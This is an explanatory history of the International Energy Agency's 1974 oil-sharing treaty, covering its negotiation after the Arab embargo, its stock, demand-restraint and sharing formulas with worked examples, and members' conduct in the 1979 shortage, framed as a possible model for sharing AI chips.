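# The International Energy Agency's 1974 oil-sharing system as a model for cooperation in a shortage of AI chips

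## Why did oil importers create a sharing agency in 1974?

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is a Paris-based organisation of oil-importing countries. Sixteen governments founded it in November 1974, a year after Arab producers cut output and embargoed the United States and the Netherlands. In the founding treaty, members agreed to hold emergency stocks, cut consumption together when supply falls far enough, and share the remaining oil by a formula. Members have since faced several shortages, most recently the Hormuz crisis of 2026, so there is a record of which promises they kept. Many governments now depend on foreign suppliers for artificial intelligence (AI) chips. Could they make a similar agreement for chips, and would they keep it in a shortage?

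An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes more from data than from hand-written rules. Developers train a model by having it process very large amounts of text, images or other data and adjusting its internal settings until its output is good. They run the model when they use the finished version. Both training and running take compute, or computing capacity, much of which comes from AI chips (also called accelerators), processors specialised for this kind of calculation. A consumer state is a country whose AI industry depends on chips made wholly or partly in other countries.

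### The cuts and the embargo

For most of the 1960s, importers had little reason to worry about oil supply. The world could produce more than it used, and the United States had spare capacity to cover a shortfall elsewhere. According to the IEA's own 1994 history, that spare capacity then disappeared. Demand grew fast, low prices discouraged investment in American fields, and the extra oil had to come mainly from the Middle East.

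On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Arab oil ministers responded to Western support for Israel with a general production cut, to be deepened each month, and an embargo on particular countries. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *The 1973 oil embargo*, the cut began at 5 per cent, and Iraq refused to join it, arguing that it punished friends and foes alike. The objection was fair, because Arab output fell from about 20.8 million barrels a day to about 15.8 million, and a drop that large was bound to affect everyone.

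The embargo applied to the United States, the Netherlands, Denmark, Portugal, Rhodesia and South Africa, while countries the producers considered friendly were to receive their usual volumes. The Dutch government had openly sided with Israel and secretly sent it ammunition and spare parts. Much of north-western Europe got its oil through Rotterdam, so an embargo on the Dutch also threatened their neighbours' supply.

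Late in 1973, Jan Lodal and Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the US National Security Council staff set out the expected losses in a secret memorandum to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. Their figures for December came from the Central Intelligence Agency.

| Country | Expected Arab oil lost (%) | Loss as a share of national oil consumption (%) |
|---|---|---|
| France | 6 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 3 |
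| West Germany | 20 | 10 |
| Italy | 20 | 14 |
| Japan | 20 | 9 |
| United States | 100 | 13 |
| Netherlands | 100 | 322 |

The forecast Dutch loss was more than three times the country's own oil consumption because the Netherlands re-exported about 80 per cent of its oil imports.

The price rise did more lasting damage than the loss of supply. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) had taken control of prices from the oil companies, and its benchmark crude rose from $2.59 a barrel to reach $11.65 on 1 January 1974. Some single cargoes sold for as much as six times the earlier price. The US General Accounting Office (GAO) report *Status Of U.S. Participation In The International Energy Agency's Emergency Sharing System* (1985) describes a "frantic scramble" in which importers bid against each other for assured supplies and drove prices up. It cites an estimate that the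 embargo cost the United States over $300 billion of output between 1974 and 1976, in 1983 dollars. Bidding cannot explain the whole rise, since producers set the official price, but importers could not resist that price while they were outbidding each other.

### How the companies spread the shortage

The embargo on the Dutch failed within about two months, mostly because oil companies, rather than governments, redirected shipments. Large oil companies bought crude in many countries and sold it in many others. A company that had planned to ship Saudi oil to Rotterdam and Iranian oil to Britain could send the Iranian cargo to Rotterdam and the Saudi cargo to Britain instead. These swaps supplied the Dutch without Arab oil and spread the total shortfall across all customers more or less in proportion. Time's *Business as Usual* reported in 1974 that Iranian and Nigerian crude meant for Britain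 and France went to Rotterdam, while the usual Dutch share of Arab crude went elsewhere.

*The Netherlands and the Oil Crisis* (Hellema, Wiebes and Witte, 2004), which draws on the archives of the ministries in The Hague, concludes that Western Europe's oil supply between October 1973 and the spring of 1974 was probably not much lower than a year before, and that the Netherlands fared better than several countries on the Arab producers' friendly list. The Dutch government banned Sunday driving and rationed petrol for three weeks. Imports were back to normal by April, although the embargo formally lasted until July. It is less certain exactly how the companies rerouted the oil. They refused the historians access to their files, and Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had told Kissinger that the US government could not determine how much oil the companies were diverting, although the two men saw signs that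 some of it was coming out of Japan's share.

The oil companies had not asked to allocate supplies. They divided the available oil in proportion to rough consumption figures, and each decision risked angering both producers and customers. The arrangement worked only as long as no powerful government forced the companies to break it.

On 21 October 1973, the British prime minister, Edward Heath, summoned the heads of Shell and BP and asked them to keep Britain fully supplied, which meant passing the cuts on to other countries. Frank McFadzean of Shell pointed out that his group was 60 per cent Dutch. Heath then turned to Eric Drake of BP, in which the British state held 51 per cent. Drake asked for the request in writing, and when Heath said he could not provide that, Drake declined to act on it. Heath threatened to use his legal power to compel the companies, but he would have had to do so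 in public.

### How Europe treated the Dutch

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of industrial market economies, had adopted oil-sharing rules for its European members in 1972. In an emergency, ships and aircraft would be supplied first. Countries would then receive 90 per cent of the remaining oil in proportion to their normal consumption, and a committee would distribute the other 10 per cent to hardship cases. But the rules took effect only if the OECD's Council agreed unanimously. When the OECD's oil committee met on 25 October 1973, the Dutch pressed for sharing, but Britain, France and the United States were reluctant. Nobody made a formal proposal because unanimity was clearly unattainable. Dutch diplomats attributed the reluctance to poor information, worry about speculation, fear of provoking the oil producers and, in some governments, the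 hope of special treatment.

The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, did no better. Its nine foreign ministers met on 5 and 6 November and issued a declaration on the Middle East that leaned towards the Arab position. The Dutch foreign minister, Max van der Stoel, signed it expecting help with oil to follow, but got only a press statement with no measures in it. The French foreign minister, Michel Jobert, argued that Dutch policy had caused the embargo, so the Dutch had no claim to help from the Common Market. The British feared that any joint step would leak and that they would then lose their favoured status.

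West Germany and Belgium, which both relied on the port of Rotterdam, were more sympathetic. Belgium's Antwerp refineries ran on crude piped from there. Hellema and colleagues found that the Dutch foreign ministry deliberately exploited uncertainty over whether the embargo covered oil in transit, so that the neighbours would see the embargo as their own problem. The Dutch economics minister, Ruud Lubbers, wanted to keep open the option of cutting exports of oil products and natural gas to the partners, and the Netherlands was ready to threaten such cuts.

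By the turn of the year, governments were also seeking their own deals with oil producers. West Germany signed a cooperation agreement with Iran worth $2.2 billion in January 1974. Italy struck deals with Libya and Saudi Arabia in February and with Iran in June. Even in the Netherlands, which opposed bilateral deals on principle, other countries' deals became an argument for joining in. Officials in the Dutch economics ministry noted that Britain, France and West Germany were offering weapons as part of such deals, and urged their own government to act before it lost its chance, but the foreign minister, Max van der Stoel, refused.

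### From Kissinger's proposal to the treaty

Kissinger made the first official proposal for a new body on 12 December 1973, in a speech to the Pilgrims Society in London. He argued that demand for oil was outrunning supply and that the war had only exposed this deeper problem. He suggested that Europe, North America and Japan set up an "Energy Action Group". On 9 January 1974, President Nixon invited consumer countries to a conference. The first list included only the larger consumers, but after Belgium and Denmark objected, all nine members of the European Community were invited.

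The Americans stated their aims for the conference most clearly in private. According to a State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger argued to Nixon on 9 February that the energy problem was manageable if consumer countries worked together, and that if they did not, the United States would suffer least and could get the best bilateral deals. His briefing notes included a warning about "ruinous competition" among consumers. Nixon wanted the Europeans to be told that they could not act independently on energy and still expect American troops to defend them. Before the conference opened, Kissinger met the British foreign secretary, Alec Douglas-Home. According to the State Department's record, he called bilateral competition "just suicidal" and asked for a consumer body that would continue after the conference.

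When thirteen countries met in Washington from 11 to 13 February, the United States offered to share part of its own petroleum in a future emergency. Before the crisis, it had been unwilling to put domestic production under a common OECD scheme. The offer was partly self-interested. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had observed that the United States, with all its Arab oil cut off, would at that moment gain more from a sharing plan than its allies would. They advised raising the subject as a longer-term matter, since American bargaining power would improve if Europe's supplies got worse.

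Twelve of the thirteen governments accepted a programme of conservation, demand restraint, emergency sharing and research, and a group to develop it. France rejected both and preferred a conference with producers. Kissinger did not wait for that conference. The State Department's published records show that he wrote on a staff memorandum in March, "I think we should make major effort to organize consumers."

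The Energy Co-ordinating Group met in Brussels from March to November 1974, for most of that time under the Belgian diplomat Etienne Davignon. Austria, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Turkey joined the original twelve members. By mid-July the group had outlined an emergency programme in which members would hold stocks, cut consumption jointly once supplies fell by 7 per cent, and then share oil automatically unless they decided otherwise. The negotiators made sharing automatic in response to the failure of October 1973. One unwilling government could prevent sharing from starting under the old rules, so they arranged for it to start on a secretariat's finding unless governments stopped it. Britain, France and West Germany also changed leaders that spring, which helped because the new leaders cared more about good relations with Washington.

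The negotiators placed the agency inside the OECD so that it would have staff and statistics from the start, and because oil producers might have seen a wholly separate organisation as hostile. This gave France a veto over the agency, because the OECD's Council had to approve it. But France abstained, as did Finland and Greece, and the Council created the IEA on 15 November 1974. Three days later, sixteen governments signed the Agreement on an International Energy Program (the I.E.P. Agreement), the treaty that sets members' emergency duties.

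### What the founders wanted

The United States supported oil sharing largely to protect the Western alliance. *The International Energy Agency's mandatory oil sharing agreement*, a later assessment for the US Department of Energy, reports that Kissinger feared the scramble for oil would strain the alliance and tilt Europe towards the Arab side. If every importer could count on a fair share, a producer would gain little by singling one of them out.

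Japan had lost about as much Arab oil as most of Europe, and it stood outside the European sharing rules. If the companies were moving cargoes away from Japan, it was giving up oil to help other countries without having any say in the matter. A treaty with a sharing formula offered more protection. That may be why Japan joined, but this is an inference from its position, and its ministers are not on record as giving that motive. Japan later took an unusual legal route into the agency. It never ratified the treaty and instead treated the decisions of the OECD Council and the IEA's Governing Board as binding enough.

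West Germany had argued since the autumn of 1973 that countries should share the shortage proportionally. It needed the port of Rotterdam to stay open, and its government would not consider a European defence outside the Atlantic alliance, so it found the American plan easier to accept than the French one. Even so, it signed its agreement with Iran two weeks before the Washington conference. Britain took longer to accept the American plan. Its diplomats concluded that Europe could not solve the energy problem without the United States, but Douglas-Home still hoped to win French support.

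The Dutch wanted the companies to stay free to move oil, because that freedom had saved them. They also wanted American leadership as a counterweight to French plans for a regulated European market. Their one complaint about the companies was that Dutch ministers had spent the crisis guessing at supplies that Shell could see, so they asked for a legal duty on companies to disclose their figures in an emergency. Belgium, whose Antwerp refineries depended on a foreign port, had an obvious interest in any rule that kept oil moving across borders. The neutral countries among the other small importers joined with a statement about their neutrality.

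### Why France stayed out and Norway got special terms

Jobert told Kissinger that France did not object to oil sharing itself. Kissinger told Douglas-Home that France objected to American leadership of the initiative. France also had practical reasons to stay out. It had state oil companies to promote and wanted governments, not multinationals, to manage supply. It hoped for a direct European understanding with the Arab states, and it took the energy question to the United Nations, where producers and poor countries would also have a voice. A bloc of oil-consuming countries would have undermined these aims. France was also losing only about 4 per cent of its oil, so it had less to gain from sharing than almost any other country in the talks, and it risked losing its reputation among the producers as a friendly country. It did not join the IEA until 1992.

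Norway agreed with the purpose of the sharing scheme and took part in the whole negotiation, but it was becoming an oil producer, and its government could not accept an automatic claim by other countries on Norwegian oil. Norway and the agency therefore signed a separate agreement on 7 February 1975. Norway took on the ordinary duties concerning information, dealings with companies, long-term policy and relations with producers. In an emergency it would contribute extra oil by cutting consumption at home and using any idle production capacity, but only "by decision of the Government". The agency's Governing Board approved these terms and recorded that no other country could invoke them as a precedent.

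## What did members promise, and how was oil to be shared?

The sixteen governments that signed the I.E.P. Agreement, unlike Norway, accepted fixed duties to hold stocks, cut consumption and share oil. The United Nations' *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (1977) contains the original wording. Members have hardly changed the emergency articles since, apart from the voting figures.

### Holding stocks

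Under Article 2, each member had to hold enough oil to maintain its consumption for at least 60 days with no net imports (imports minus exports). Members work out the amount from their average daily figures for the previous calendar year. The Governing Board, on which every member government has a seat, had to choose a date for moving to 90 days. According to the IEA's 1994 history, the Board raised the level to 70 days in mid-1976 and then by about six days a year, reaching 90 on 1 January 1980. The requirement is still 90 days, according to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*.

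The treaty calls this amount the emergency reserve commitment. It depends on net imports, so a country that produces much of its own oil needs only small stocks, and a net exporter has no commitment. The commitment also shrinks when a country's imports fall, even if they may soon recover. In 1982, after several years of falling demand, the Board asked members to "make efforts" to hold 90 days of their average imports over the previous three years if that was higher than their commitment. It made an exception for countries whose consumption had clearly fallen for good.

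Article 3 allows two substitutes for stored oil. One is the ability to switch to another fuel, if the government controls the switch, can make it within a month and has a secure supply of the replacement. The other is idle production capacity that the government can bring into use during an emergency. The Board was supposed to decide by July 1975 how much credit to give for each, but it had still not done so in 1994, so in practice members met the commitment with oil alone. Members choose how to hold that oil, and the IEA's *Oil Security Toolkit* describes this flexibility as substantial.

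Under an annex to the treaty, members may count oil in refinery tanks, bulk terminals, barges and tankers in port toward their required reserves, but not oil in pipelines, tank trucks, service stations, military stores or tankers at sea. They may count oil stored abroad if the host government has agreed not to obstruct its transfer in an emergency.

The list also includes working stocks, which companies need for everyday operations, and the oil at the bottom of storage tanks. Members therefore had to subtract any oil they could not use even in the worst emergency. Until they agreed how to measure this amount, each subtracted a flat 10 per cent. This correction was rough, so a country with 90 days of reserves on paper might not last 90 days without imports. GAO's *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency* (1981) called the official picture of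 emergency reserves misleading.

Most members kept this promise, though a few fell short at times. The countries that belonged to the agency in 1994 together held stocks equal to 109 days of net imports in July 1975 and 113 days in July 1979. The Board gave Austria, Turkey and, later, France extra time to meet the requirement when they joined.

### Cutting consumption

Each member must also keep a programme of demand restraint ready. Under Article 13, when the group loses oil equal to at least 7 per cent of its normal consumption, every member must cut its own consumption by 7 per cent. Under Article 14, a loss of 12 per cent or more raises the required cut to 10 per cent. Normal consumption is measured over the most recent four quarters for which the agency has figures, allowing one quarter for collecting them. For an emergency that began in January, that would be roughly the year to the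 previous September. This baseline stays fixed throughout the emergency.

Each government chooses its own measures for cutting oil use. The IEA's history mentions speed limits, bans on weekend driving, fuel rationing, rules on heating and lighting, and higher taxes on oil products. Members had not agreed whether softer steps, such as publicity campaigns, were enough to satisfy the treaty. Members must have measures ready that can cut oil use by up to 10 per cent, according to the IEA's *Demand Restraint Measures*. A member that holds more than its required reserves may use the extra oil instead of cutting consumption, so one with very large stocks could avoid cuts altogether.

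Stocks have to cover any loss that remains after these cuts. If the group loses 7 per cent, lower consumption covers all of it. At 11 per cent, lower consumption covers 7 points and stocks cover 4. At 12 per cent, the required cut rises to 10 per cent and stocks cover only 2 points. Consumers therefore bear suddenly more of the loss when it reaches 12 per cent, and stocks last longer.

Article 15 covers an emergency that lasts long enough to run down stocks. The Secretariat, the agency's permanent staff in Paris, adds up the stocks that members were supposed to have used. When the total reaches or is about to reach half of their reserve commitments, the Secretariat reports this to the Management Committee, made up of senior officials from each member. The committee meets within 72 hours and has another 48 to propose further measures, such as a deeper cut in consumption. The Board then meets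 within 48 hours and decides within 48 more. The treaty sets no percentage for a deeper cut, and members need not make one unless the Board votes for it by a special majority.

### The sharing formula

Article 7 gives each member a supply right, the amount of oil it may keep in an emergency. The calculation starts from permitted consumption (normal consumption minus the required 7 or 10 per cent) and the total oil available to the group, including members' own production.

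- Group shortfall = the group's permitted consumption − the oil available to the group
- Drawdown obligation = group shortfall × (the member's reserve commitment ÷ the group's total reserve commitment)
- Supply right = permitted consumption − drawdown obligation
- Allocation right or obligation = supply right − (domestic production + actual net imports)

If the last figure is positive, the member has an allocation right and may claim that much oil from the others. If it is negative, the member has an allocation obligation and must hand over that much.

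Suppose the group has only three members. Country A consumes 10 units of oil a day and produces 5 of them. B and C each consume 5 units and import everything. Supply to the group falls by 2 units, of which B loses 1.5 and C loses 0.5. The loss is 10 per cent of the group's consumption of 20, so each country must cut consumption by 7 per cent. Permitted consumption is 18.6 units, but only 18 are available, which leaves a shortfall of 0.6. Each country normally imports 5 units, so their reserve commitments are equal and each must draw 0.2 from stocks.

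| Units of oil a day | A | B | C | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Supply lost | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Supply before sharing | 10 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 18 |
| Permitted consumption | 9.3 | 4.65 | 4.65 | 18.6 |
| Drawdown obligation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Supply right | 9.1 | 4.45 | 4.45 | 18 |
| Receives (+) or hands over (−) | −0.9 | +0.95 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Final consumption | 9.3 | 4.65 | 4.65 | 18.6 |

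A gives B 0.9 and C gives B 0.05. After each country adds 0.2 from its stocks, all three consume 7 per cent less than normal. Without sharing, B would have lost 30 per cent of its oil and A would have lost none.

The example also shows that a country that produces much of its own oil is likely to have to give up oil to the others. Cuts in consumption depend on how much oil a country uses, but losses usually fall on imports, and A imports only half of its oil. If the three countries had lost equal amounts of imports, A would still have had to give up 0.23 units a day. If an embargo had hit A alone, it would have received 1.1 units a day. GAO similarly concluded that the United States, which also produced much of its own oil, would have to give up oil in most disruptions but would gain in an embargo like that of 1973. The US State Department disagreed, arguing that in some cases without an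 embargo the country would owe nothing. Some governments and companies also objected that the formula took too little account of members' different economic needs.

Members that neglect their other duties are worse off, because the Secretariat calculates supply rights as if every member had met its duties. If B has no stocks, for example, it still gets only 4.45 units, so its consumption falls by 11 per cent instead of 7. If C has stocks but does nothing to cut consumption, it must draw 0.55 units a day from them instead of 0.2. A member that saves more than the treaty requires does not have to share the extra savings.

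Buying more oil does not help a member either. If A outbids C for 0.5 units, A's obligation rises from 0.9 to 1.4, so A must pass on the extra oil, and C can now claim 0.45. Allan Mendelowitz of GAO told Congress in *Renewal of Authorities for U.S. Participation in the International Energy Program* (1988) that this would discourage countries from seeking more than their share. A country that expects to receive its share also has less reason to buy in a panic. But these incentives are much weaker before sharing begins, because until then a country can keep whatever it buys.

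### When only one member is short

An embargo on one small country may barely change the group's total supply. Article 17 therefore provides for sharing when one member's loss of oil would cut its consumption by more than 7 per cent. Under Article 8, that member absorbs the first 7 per cent, and the others make up the rest in proportion to their normal consumption.

Suppose B loses 1 unit a day and the other members lose nothing. The group has lost only 5 per cent of its oil, too little to trigger Article 13, but B has lost 20 per cent. B absorbs 0.35 and may claim the other 0.65, of which A supplies 0.43 and C 0.22. A and C need not cut consumption to do this, since they can use stocks or any other means.

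Sharing can also start when one major region of a country is short of oil, if that country's oil market is poorly connected. The other members then owe less, because their obligations are calculated as if the country's other regions will contribute too.

### How the system starts

Article 19 sets out the steps by which sharing begins unless governments vote to stop it.

After consulting oil companies, the Secretariat must make a finding when a large enough loss has occurred or "can reasonably be expected to occur". The Management Committee meets within 48 hours to check the figures and reports to the Governing Board within another 48. The Board meets within 48 hours of that report. It then has another 48 hours in which a special majority can stop the measures, limit them or change their timing. Otherwise, members must carry out the measures within 15 days. The IEA's history puts the longest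 possible delay at 24 days, and the Board can shorten it.

A member that thinks the Secretariat is too slow can ask it for a finding. If none comes within 72 hours, the member can take the matter to the Management Committee and then to the Board, which can vote by ordinary majority to start the measures. The Board can also agree unanimously on emergency measures that the treaty does not mention. That power mattered later, when members turned to more flexible procedures.

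The trigger percentages are fixed, but applying them takes judgement. The agency knows normal consumption from monthly statistics, but it has to estimate how much oil will arrive in the coming weeks. The Secretariat must also decide whether the cause of a loss qualifies. In a letter of June 1980, the agency's executive director, Ulf Lantzke, wrote that sharing was for export cuts with economic or political motives, war and other hostile acts, and major natural disasters. He excluded ordinary market fluctuations, companies' routine difficulties, strikes, and losses that would soon end.

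### Who can stop it

In the United Nations text of 1974, each of the sixteen members has three general votes, and they share another 100 votes according to how much oil they consume. The United States has 51 of the 148 combined votes, Japan 18, West Germany 11, and Italy and Britain 9 each. An ordinary majority requires 60 per cent of the combined votes and half of the general votes cast.

Stopping group-wide measures is harder. It takes 60 per cent of the combined votes and 36 general votes, so at least twelve of the sixteen countries must agree. Any five members, however small, can therefore keep the measures in force. The United States cannot do so alone, but it can with Italy or Britain.

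Members made it harder still to deny help to a single country. Stopping that help takes 42 general votes, which means fourteen of the sixteen countries, and consumption votes do not count. The country in trouble therefore keeps its help if two others side with it. A single opponent could have blocked help under the European rules of 1972.

Members have changed the numbers as countries have joined. The table compares the 1974 text with a 2004 copy of the IEA's *Agreement On An International Energy Programme* and with the February 2022 version in *Agreement on an International Energy Program* on Likumi.lv, Latvia's official legal database.

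| Text | Members with votes | US share of combined votes | Countries needed to stop group-wide measures | Countries needed to stop help to one member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 16 | 51 of 148 | 12 | 14 |
| 2004 | 25 | 46 of 175 | 19 | 22 |
| 2022 | 30 | 45 of 190 | 23 | 27 |

The American share has fallen from about 34 to 24 per cent, but stopping the measures is still about as hard as it was in 1974.

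### Moving the oil

The formula determines how much oil each country may have, but companies own most of the oil and the ships, so they would carry out the sharing. According to the IEA's history, the Secretariat would calculate each member's right or obligation every month and tell the companies, which would consider those figures when adjusting their own shipments. If gaps remained, companies would offer to supply or receive particular cargoes. With help from industry experts, the Secretariat would match these offers, and the executive director would approve the matches. As a last resort, governments would order companies to deliver.

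Most oil would keep moving through ordinary trade. Mendelowitz cited the analyst Daniel Badger, who estimated from the agency's practice runs that the system would have to redirect no more than 5 per cent of normal trade. Under the treaty, members are to keep to normal supply channels as far as possible.

Members may go on exporting to countries outside the group. Under Article 11, the group should also not try to increase its share of the world's oil during an emergency, and should take account of the position of individual non-members. These rules give non-members some protection but no claim on the group's oil.

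### The price of shared oil

A country with an allocation right still has to pay for the oil. Under Article 10, the price should follow the "price conditions prevailing for comparable commercial transactions". It can be unclear which transactions are comparable, because in a shortage a cargo bought on the spot market for immediate delivery can cost far more than the same oil under a long-term contract.

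The Governing Board at first preferred contract prices and told companies not to make abnormal profits. Many governments and companies disliked this, and it became doubtful that companies would volunteer oil for sharing if they could sell it elsewhere for more. In 1983, the Board dropped the preference and decided that comparable transactions could include any kind of sale. In 1994, it added that buyer and seller should negotiate the price themselves. Mendelowitz expected most sellers to ask for spot prices, although he thought sharing would keep those prices lower than they would otherwise be.

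The formula therefore protects a country's access to oil but does not make the oil affordable. Mendelowitz expected some members to eventually choose not to buy their full share if prices stayed high. He thought this would be a sign that sharing should end, because the formula used consumption figures from before the price rise and countries differ in how much they cut back when oil becomes expensive.

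Buyers who think a price is unreasonable can take the matter to the agency, and a standing group of government representatives examines it. In 1980, the Board set up an arbitration centre for disputes between buyers and sellers. The centre cannot rule on whether a government has met its treaty obligations.

### What companies must disclose

As the Dutch had wanted, the treaty requires each government to collect information from oil companies in its territory and pass it to the Secretariat. In normal times, this includes the companies' finances, investments, production, stocks, costs and prices, and how they divide crude oil among their customers, but not trade secrets, individual sales or customer lists. To run the emergency system, the Secretariat also needs figures on consumption, supply, reserves and transport. It must keep company information confidential.

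In an emergency, the agency can ask for much more detail. The main oil companies report directly to the agency, and each government reports for the other companies. Their figures cover production, imports, exports and stocks, including oil at sea, for the current month, the two months before and the two months ahead. By 1994, about forty companies were cooperating, and together they handled roughly 70 per cent of the international oil supply.

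These duties bind governments, and companies have to comply only where national law requires it. Many companies also feared that planning shipments together would break competition law. In 1975, the US Congress gave them a legal defence for work they did for the agency, but it had to be renewed regularly. The European Commission gave a less formal assurance in 1976 and a formal exemption in 1983.

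### What happens if a member breaks its promise

The treaty makes the Board's decisions binding and requires members to pass any laws needed to carry them out. It contains no penalties. According to the IEA's history, the negotiators did not plan formal sanctions, and the words "enforcement", "sanction" and "penalty" do not appear in the text.

A member that fails to hold stocks or cut consumption has to absorb the shortfall itself, because its supply right does not increase. But this does nothing to make a country hand over oil. If A refuses to give up its 0.9 units in the three-country example, it can go on consuming 10 units a day, as it did before the crisis. B receives only 0.05 units from C, adds 0.2 from its own stocks, and ends up with 3.75, a quarter less than normal. The treaty sets out no punishment for A and no compensation for B.

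The Governing Board might withhold some benefits from a member in A's position, but a country with plenty of oil would not miss them until it needed help itself. The IEA's history places more weight on members' interest in keeping the system working, since one serious failure could lead others to stop complying and leave everyone as exposed as in 1973. That is a stronger reason to comply for a government that expects to need help later than for one that expects to give oil in most crises, which was how GAO saw the United States.

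A member can leave, but it must give twelve months' notice, and none could give notice in the first three years. A government that wanted to keep its oil in a sudden crisis could therefore not leave in time. It would have to break the treaty or persuade the other members not to apply it.

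## What did members do in the oil shortages of 1979 and 1980?

The treaty's first test came four years after members signed it, but the sharing rules never took effect. The group lost too little oil to reach the 7 per cent trigger, so no government had a legal duty to cut consumption or hand over oil.

### How much oil was missing?

Political and labour unrest disrupted Iranian oil production during 1978, and exports virtually stopped in December. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Selected Diplomatic Posts*, sent in February 1979, put the loss at 5 million barrels a day. Other producers had increased their output, so the world was short by only about 2 million.

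IEA members used about 40 million barrels of oil a day, so they would have had to lose about 2.8 million, or 7 per cent, to reach the trigger. Even if they had borne the whole world shortfall of 2 million barrels a day, they would have lost only 5 per cent, and other importers bore part of it. The agency's legal adviser, Richard Scott, in *Role of the IEA in World Energy Supplies*, put the group's shortfall at about half the trigger level. That fits with the members' share of oil use outside the communist countries, since three-quarters of the shortfall, roughly their share, would be 1.5 million barrels a day, or just under 4 per cent of their consumption.

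These figures were rough. GAO's 1981 report found the IEA's data on production, trade and stocks so unreliable that the Secretariat could not have said with confidence whether the group had lost 7 per cent. According to the IEA's history, some members had lost more than that by March.

The shortage may also have been brief. Iran resumed exports in March and was producing 4 million barrels a day by April. *A Crisis of Oil Information*, by the journalist Brian Donovan (1981), draws on confidential agency, government and company papers. In one internal paper, the US Energy Department based the estimated shortfall of 2 million barrels a day on the assumption that Iran would produce only about 800,000 barrels a day until early 1980. In an analysis of 28 March, the Secretariat concluded that importers were receiving oil but that it was "sticking in the distribution system". Yet on 22 May, ministers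 from the member countries still described a shortfall of 2 million barrels a day as a reality.

Oil companies replied that Iran's new government was unstable and that it was prudent to prepare for another interruption. That fear was reasonable and explains why companies wanted to store more oil, but it doesn't show how much oil was missing.

### The 5 per cent pledge

In February the United States asked other members to agree on a joint cut in demand. It argued that letting prices rise until demand fell would cause inflation, probably a recession, and a permanently higher OPEC price. The Americans expected the strongest resistance from West Germany and Japan. The Germans preferred to let higher prices reduce demand, and could afford to pay them. The Japanese government feared it would have to cut oil supplies to industry.

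The Governing Board met on 1 and 2 March and agreed that members would reduce their demand on the world market by about 2 million barrels a day, or 5 per cent of their consumption. This was enough to make up the entire world shortfall. Each government could choose its own methods, such as saving energy, switching to other fuels, producing more oil at home or letting domestic prices rise.

But the Board recorded that governments were expressing their "firm political determination", not making a legally binding commitment. The 5 per cent target applied to the whole group, and each country was to treat it as guidance. No government had its own figure to meet, so it was hard to hold any of them responsible for a poor result. Members also had trouble measuring their savings, because they had to compare actual consumption with an estimate of what it would otherwise have been.

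Governments at least continued to treat the pledge as important. In May, ministers promised stronger measures and extended the pledge into 1980. A British government memorandum, written before the June summits in Strasbourg and Tokyo and published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, described the 5 per cent cut as essential to solving both the supply and price problems. In October the Board was still asking for continued or greater effort to reach the target by the end of the year.

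Members did not reach the savings target. According to GAO's 1981 report, the United States and a few others did better than the remaining members, which cut their expected consumption by an average of only 2.6 per cent. The US State Department thought GAO was too harsh, because total savings had reached about 1.5 million barrels a day, or 3.5 per cent, by the last quarter of 1979. By either measure, the savings were useful but too small, and most came too late. A senior State Department official conceded in March 1981 that the decision "was not effective and involved no binding commitments".

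### Companies and governments fill their tanks

In the first weeks of the crisis, companies used some of their stocks. A few governments let companies' stocks fall below the required level, stopped buying for strategic reserves, or urged buyers to stay away from the spot market. GAO's 1985 report describes a later rush to build stocks that raised the group's total by 14 per cent, or 387 million barrels. The report gives no start or end date for the increase, but the IEA's emergency allocation coordinator, Joachim Koenig, found that companies had built up excessive stocks in the spring and early summer.

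The increase in stocks averaged about 2.1 million barrels a day if it took six months, roughly as much as the estimated world shortfall, or 1.4 million if it took nine. Some of it would have happened anyway, because companies normally put heating oil aside before winter. Even so, members were adding to the demand they had promised to reduce. A country that used less petrol did not relieve the market if its oil companies stored the oil it saved.

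Koenig told company representatives that governments had contributed to petrol shortages and higher spot prices by pressing companies, from about 1 April, to rebuild their heating oil stocks. He thought governments had underestimated how quickly the industry could do this. Robert Dolph, president of Exxon International, had told a US Senate committee in March that there was "no hope" of normal heating oil stocks before winter, but stocks were back to normal by early autumn.

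Buyers also had good reason to worry about their next cargo, because Iran, Libya and other producers were moving oil from long-term contracts to the spot market, where they could charge more. Some member governments and oil companies then signed direct deals with OPEC producers at spot prices. The official price of crude rose from about $12–13 a barrel in December 1978 to $25–30 a year later and $30–37 by December 1980.

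The agency urged members to stop buying expensive spot oil, but it could not force them to. Donovan reports that oil company representatives walked out of a meeting with the agency on 18 May when the conversation turned to price, because their lawyers had warned them that a joint effort to influence prices might break US competition law.

Members might have avoided the price rise by cutting consumption. GAO judged that effective cuts of less than 7 per cent could by themselves have more than made up for the lost oil. That is consistent with the size of the world shortfall, which equalled 5 per cent of the group's consumption. The cuts would have prevented the price rise only if companies had not stored the oil saved and producers had kept up their output.

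GAO also cited a Secretariat analysis, which concluded that stocks equal to about six days' consumption would have covered the shortfall in the first three months of the interruption and significantly affected prices. That is roughly 240 million barrels, or 2.7 million a day for 90 days. Members had that much oil in storage, but releasing it would have been harder than the calculation suggests. Companies owned most of the stocks and might have kept them even if governments had relaxed the rules. In some countries, the law might have allowed emergency stocks to be used only after a 7 per cent loss. The US government had also argued in February against relying on stocks, because nobody knew how long the interruption would last and members might run short the following winter.

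### Sweden asks the others for oil

Sweden depended heavily on the spot market, and its government limited what companies could charge for oil products. When spot prices rose in early 1979, companies could make more money by selling elsewhere, and Sweden soon lost more than 7 per cent of its supply. In May it asked the agency to start sharing under Article 17, the rule for a shortage in a single member country. This was the only formal request to activate sharing in the agency's first twenty years.

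The Governing Board considered Sweden's request immediately after the ministers' meeting of 22 May. Too few members supported it, so the Board asked the Secretariat to investigate further and consult the oil companies. The Secretariat blamed the shortage on a severe winter, reduced deliveries from the Soviet Union, technical problems and Sweden's price ceilings. It concluded that there was no real oil emergency and that the shortage would end if Sweden took steps at home, including raising its ceilings.

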